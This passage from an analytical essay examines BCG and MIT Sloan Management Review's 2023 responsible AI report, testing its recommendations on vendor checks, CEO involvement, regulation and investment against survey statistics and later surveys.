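The 2023 survey was conducted too early to measure the effect of the AI Act, and the 2025 survey provides only indirect evidence. In 2025, 87% of respondents said internal bodies were primarily holding their organisation accountable for its use of AI, while 7.5% named external regulators. BCG concludes that the strongest pressure comes from inside companies and suggests that visible failures of generative AI may be the reason.

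Regulation could still have a substantial effect despite this result, because respondents were asked only for their primary source of accountability. For most managers that is their boss or the board, whatever the law requires. If a board ordered an audit because it feared a fine, the source would still count as internal.

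## What did the report advise executives to do, and does the evidence support it?

Renieris and colleagues give executives five recommendations. The advice on third-party tools is the soundest, mainly because it makes sense whatever the survey found. The case for involving the CEO and spending more depends on correlations, which don't show that either improves results.

| Recommendation | What it asks for | Survey result offered for it |
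|---|---|---|
| Mature the programme quickly | Extend it across the organisation and to more kinds of risk, instead of working ad hoc | 71% of organisations were not Leaders |
| Evaluate third-party tools properly | Use several kinds of check, including checks on the vendor's own practices | Organisations with seven methods found lapses more than twice as often as those with three |
| Prepare for regulation | Set up structured risk management before new rules arrive | Regulated organisations included more Leaders and reported fewer failures |
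| Engage the CEO | Have the CEO take part in hiring, target setting or product discussions | Organisations with hands-on CEOs reported 58% more business benefits |
| Invest more | Expand budgets and teams, and don't cut them | Fewer than half of respondents thought their company was prepared to invest enough |

### Starting early

Brown writes that the gap between leading and lagging companies is widening. The published figures show more companies in the top group, but not that the gap between that group and the rest has grown.

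A better argument for speed is that programmes take time to build, although BCG and MIT are inconsistent about how long. According to Stackpole's account of the 2022 survey, companies need three years on average to begin seeing business benefits. In an article for CEOs, BCG says it takes three years to put a fully mature programme in place. If both are right, the benefits begin only when the programme is fully mature, which would be odd.

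BCG also advises companies to expand responsible AI before they expand AI itself. Mills, Singer and colleagues report in *Responsible AI Is About More Than Avoiding Risk* that companies with this priority had nearly 30% fewer AI failures in the 2022 survey. The article for CEOs claims a larger benefit, "half as many failures", and cites BCG's experience as the basis. Even the 30% difference may have little to do with responsible AI, since a company that puts off expanding its AI has fewer systems that can fail.

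BCG argues that companies should prepare for regulation because basic governance will be useful whatever form the rules take. This argument doesn't depend on the disputed comparison between regulated and unregulated organisations, and events have supported it. A company that built a compliance project around the EU's proposed liability directive lost some of that work when the Commission dropped the proposal, but a list of the company's AI systems, with someone in charge of each, would be useful under any law.

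### Checking vendors' tools

Only half of MIT Sloan Management Review's panel agreed that responsible AI programmes effectively address third-party risks, and the panellists disagreed about how programmes should do so. Radhika Alla of the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, wanted companies to evaluate the tools they buy as rigorously as those they build. Linda Leopold, head of responsible AI at the clothing company H&M, thought that bought tools need different methods. Belona Sonna, a doctoral candidate at the Australian National University, argued that a responsible AI programme can't handle these risks alone and recommended a related risk management system for third-party tools.

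Alla and Leopold can both be right, because different methods can be equally rigorous. A company that builds a hiring tool can inspect the data it trained the tool on. A buyer usually can't, but it can test the tool on its own past applicants, which can be just as rigorous. If a vendor allows neither inspection nor testing, Alla's principle would require the buyer to reject the tool, which is easier if other vendors offer something similar.

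A bigger problem in 2023 was that buyers had few standards for judging tools. Ashley Casovan, then head of the Responsible AI Institute, said there was no industry standard for integrating third-party tools. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, said certifying such tools as responsible would require minimum standards that did not exist. This weakens one of the checks on BCG's list, the pre-certification of vendors, because without an agreed standard a certificate shows only that a vendor met whatever test the certifier chose.

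The magazine drew three practical steps from the panel:

- make an inventory of all the AI in use, to reduce shadow AI
- extend the responsible AI programme to bought tools, with rules for buying them and for managing them afterwards
- revise the programme regularly as technology and law change

These are good recommendations, and they don't depend on the survey's statistics. Nobody can check a tool without knowing that the company uses it. An inventory would also show how many systems were bought and how many were built in-house, which the 55% figure doesn't include. Rules for the period after purchase matter because vendors update their products, so a credit model that passed a bias test in January may have changed by June. Alka Patel, formerly the US Defense Department's chief of responsible AI, therefore wanted organisations to keep evaluating tools after buying them.

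BCG adds that companies can start with their existing process for vetting suppliers, but should supplement it with audits and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. This advice is more useful than a target number of checks.

### The evidence on CEOs

According to BCG, 28% of CEOs were hands-on, and their companies reported 58% more business benefits from responsible AI than other companies did. Companies with an involved CEO were also more likely to invest in responsible AI (39% against 22%) and to say they were prepared for AI regulation (79% against 22%).

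The last two results are probably separate, although they share the 22% and their other figures differ by only one digit. BCG's press release gives the 39% for investment, while the summary gives the 79% for regulation and spells it out as "nearly four out of five", so the 79% isn't a typing error. If 28% of companies have an involved CEO and 72% don't, the 79% implies that 38% of all companies should feel prepared (0.28 × 79 + 0.72 × 22). In the Middle East, 38% did, according to Zawya's *84% of Middle East organizations consider AI a top priority*. With 39% in place of 79%, the total would be only 27%. A regional figure can't confirm a global one, but it makes a mix-up less likely.

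It is less clear what the 79% felt prepared for, because the EU was still negotiating the AI Act when they responded in spring 2023.

#### What "58% more benefits" means

The regional release carried by Zawya lists six benefits of responsible AI, with the share of Middle Eastern organisations that reported each:

| Benefit | Share |
|---|---|
| Better products or services | 43% |
| Customer retention | 43% |
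| Faster innovation | 41% |
| Long-term profitability | 30% |
| Brand differentiation | 27% |
| Recruiting and retaining staff | 16% |

The shares add up to 200%, or an average of two benefits per organisation. If the global average was also two, and "58% more benefits" refers to the number of benefits ticked, companies with hands-on CEOs ticked about 2.7 of the six benefits listed and the others about 1.7, so the headline result would be a difference of one benefit. The figure could also mean that 58% more companies reported at least one benefit, for example 47% compared with 30%.

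Neither reading means that companies with hands-on CEOs earned 58% more from responsible AI, because a tick for slightly easier recruiting counts as much as a tick for a large rise in profits. Some of the benefits may also be impressions rather than measured results. Mills and colleagues report that half of the Leaders in 2022 credited responsible AI with better products or services, but Stackpole reports that only 41% of Leaders had seen any measurable business benefit. If both figures cover the same Leaders, at least 9% of Leaders ticked a benefit that they had not measured.

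#### Why CEOs may not be the cause

Causation could run the other way. CEOs like to be associated with success, so a CEO whose responsible AI team has just helped win a large customer has a good reason to join the team's next product discussion.

The definition of "hands-on" could also explain the gap. A company without a responsible AI programme has nobody to hire for it and no targets to set, so its CEO can hardly count as hands-on, and it has no benefits to report. If such companies made up 37% of the group without hands-on CEOs, they would account for the whole 58% gap even if CEOs made no difference (1 ÷ 0.63 is about 1.58). BCG doesn't say whether the researchers excluded these companies.

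Mature programmes could explain both the CEO's involvement and the reported benefits. In the 2022 survey, 47% of Leaders involved the CEO, more than double the share among other companies, and Leaders were on average 2.8 times as likely to report the three benefits for which Mills and colleagues give figures. If 47% of Leaders and 20% of Non-Leaders had hands-on CEOs in 2023, which gives the reported total of 28%, Leaders would make up about half of the companies with hands-on CEOs and about a fifth of the others. Assuming Leaders still reported 2.8 times as many benefits, companies with hands-on CEOs would report 36% more benefits than the others even if the CEO's involvement had no effect.

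BCG writes that the 58% holds "regardless of their leader status". If the researchers found the same gap among Leaders and Non-Leaders separately, maturity explains less of the gap. It could still explain some, because Non-Leaders range from companies with decent programmes to companies with almost nothing, and hands-on CEOs are probably more common at those with better programmes.

Finally, each respondent reported both the CEO's involvement and the benefits. Kaltsonoudi, Tsigilis and Karteroliotis explain in *Common method bias in research designs using self-report tools* (2022) that getting both measures from the same person can distort the estimated link between them. BCG calls the respondents executives, so a few may have been CEOs describing their own involvement.

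#### Later surveys

Other consultancy surveys have found similar links. McKinsey's *The state of AI*, based on 1,491 responses from July 2024, reports that CEO oversight of AI governance was among the factors most closely correlated with a self-reported effect of generative AI on profits. There too, 28% of respondents said their CEO had this role, but formal responsibility for governance is not the same as joining product discussions. The share was smaller at large companies, so company size might also explain such links. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that companies earning the most from AI were twice as likely as others to report committed senior leaders. Only 92 respondents were in that group, and the description of commitment included continued funding, so the result can't separate leadership from funding.

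The World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026) repeats a later, bolder claim by BCG that companies with deeply engaged leaders are 12 times more likely to be among the top 5% in AI innovation. If half of all companies have such leaders, about 9% of those companies would be in the top group, compared with 0.8% of the others, so most companies with engaged leaders would still fall outside it.

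These surveys make the correlation more credible, but they don't show what causes it, because they also rely on the same person to report both leadership and results. Following the same companies over time would be a better test. McKinsey could start now with the 552 people who answered both its 2025 and 2026 surveys, and check whether companies whose leaders became more involved went on to report larger gains than similar companies whose leaders didn't.

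#### What the CEO should actually do

In its article for CEOs, BCG advises them to align responsible AI with the company's values, appoint one senior person to run it, connect it to existing risk committees, and talk about it to staff and the board. Most of this is delegation and communication, but the survey measured whether CEOs took part in hiring, target-setting or product discussions. Even if CEO involvement accounted for all of the 58%, that would not show that BCG's steps work.

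McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), a survey of about 500 organisations, provides some separate evidence for appointing one person. Organisations with clear owners for responsible AI, such as dedicated governance roles, had an average maturity score of 2.6 on a four-level scale, compared with 1.8 for those without a clearly accountable function. However, the score includes governance, so appointing an owner may raise it directly.

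The CEO's influence also has limits. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team*, Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore argued that top executives may set strategic direction, but putting responsible AI into practice depends on the people who deploy the systems. For example, a CEO can require a bias test for every hiring tool, but someone in human resources still has to run it.

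### How much to spend

In the panel's last poll of 2023, 11 of 13 experts did not agree that companies were investing adequately in responsible AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Is Your Organization Investing Enough in Responsible AI?*. Not all 11 called the investment inadequate, because some neither agreed nor disagreed. One of these, Triveni Gandhi of the software company Dataiku, said that programmes vary widely and that companies lack clear expectations to guide their investment.

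The experts who did see a shortfall mostly blamed commercial pressure. Chesterman said the rush into generative AI had led technology companies to shrink their safety teams. Marwala said only 20% of the companies aware of AI risks were investing in responsible AI programmes, but the article gives no source for this figure.

The magazine also cites its survey, saying that fewer than half of respondents believed their company was prepared to make adequate investments. But respondents were asked how far their organisation was prepared "to invest (reduce revenue, increase costs)" to comply with responsible AI initiatives. That measures willingness to accept a cost, and the question doesn't include the word "adequate". A company that already spends enough could truthfully answer that it isn't prepared to give up more revenue.

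David Hardoon of Union Bank of the Philippines pointed out that companies face different standards and have not agreed on what level of responsibility is sufficient. The returns on a safety programme are also hard to measure, because its best outcome is that nothing goes wrong. MIT Sloan Management Review acknowledges that companies that don't look for failures also seem to have none.

A company can rarely tell from its own record whether the money it spent on a responsible AI programme was well spent, because in most years it would see no incident with or without one. About 8% of organisations in McKinsey's 2026 survey reported AI incidents. If a programme halved that rate, a researcher would need roughly 550 companies with the programme and 550 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

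The magazine suggests tracking other measures in the meantime, such as training, leadership commitment and how widely staff have adopted the programme. These show whether a company is making an effort, but not whether its AI causes less harm. A company could also run direct tests, such as planting ten known faults in a test version of a tool and counting how many its reviewers find. This would give a result within weeks, which the company could compare with the cost of the review.

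McKinsey found that organisations spending at least $25 million on responsible AI had more mature programmes and were far more likely to report large profits from AI. It concluded that such spending is "a key enabler" of value. But a company that already makes a lot of money from AI can more easily afford $25 million and has more AI to oversee. The survey doesn't show whether a smaller company should spend $100,000 or $1 million.

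### Does BCG's interest matter?

BCG advises companies on responsible AI, and all five recommendations in the report by Renieris and colleagues call for more of it. The reader who dismissed the report as marketing summed up its ending as "You should just give all your money away". That complaint is reasonable about the call to invest, which gives no amount and no way to tell when spending is too high, but it is unfair to the advice on vendors, much of which a company can follow with its own staff.

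The researchers published their sample size and how they identified Leaders, which many consultancy surveys don't do. According to Sayed, the 2022 edition also states that its authors directed the research. However, one of the three authors in both years worked for BCG. The MIT Sloan Management Review method note also doesn't explain how the researchers measured business benefits or CEO involvement, so outsiders can't check the findings that support the most self-interested advice.

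Panellists with no consulting to sell reached some of the same conclusions. Marwala and Chesterman both thought companies were neglecting AI risks, and Sonna wanted more than a responsible AI programme for third-party tools. Their agreement is the better defence of the report's advice, although BCG and the magazine chose the panel together, and specialists in responsible AI are likely to think it deserves more money. It supports the view that companies were doing too little, but not the 58% figure or the idea that a CEO's involvement would fix the problem.

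### BCG's advice in 2026

The 2023 report's first recommendation was to move quickly, though it also asked for broader programmes. After the 2025 survey, BCG complained that many companies were putting speed before substance. Nearly a quarter were rolling out basics such as policies and training quickly, while 30% were building deeper programmes even if that slowed them down. BCG didn't exactly reverse itself, but an executive reading the 2023 report in a hurry could easily have noticed only the advice about speed.

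The 2026 article lists six elements of a mature programme:

- an inventory of AI systems, with a risk assessment for each
- clear governance, preferably under one senior executive
- reviews matched to risk, so that low-risk uses pass quickly
- controls at each stage of software development
- testing that combines automated tools with human judgement
- continuous monitoring, with a plan for responding to failures

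The list is more practical than the 2023 recommendations. Matching reviews to risk is the most useful addition, because it helps a company decide which tools need fewer checks. Suppose a company has 100 AI tools, and ten of them affect decisions about people, such as loans or hiring. Doing three checks on every tool would take 300 in total. Doing seven on each of the ten sensitive tools and one on each of the others would take 160, and the tools that can do the most harm would get more than twice as many checks.

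Testing and monitoring also address a weakness in the 2023 advice, which a company could follow by collecting contract clauses and certificates without ever trying out a tool. A response plan is especially important for a buyer, who may be unable to repair a faulty tool and needs another way to do the work while the vendor fixes it. The controls on software development will help less at companies that only buy AI, which made up more than half of those surveyed in 2023.

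BCG recommends two of its own testing products in the article, one of them open source, so its commercial interest is easier to see than in 2023. The article does not compare failures at companies with and without the six elements.
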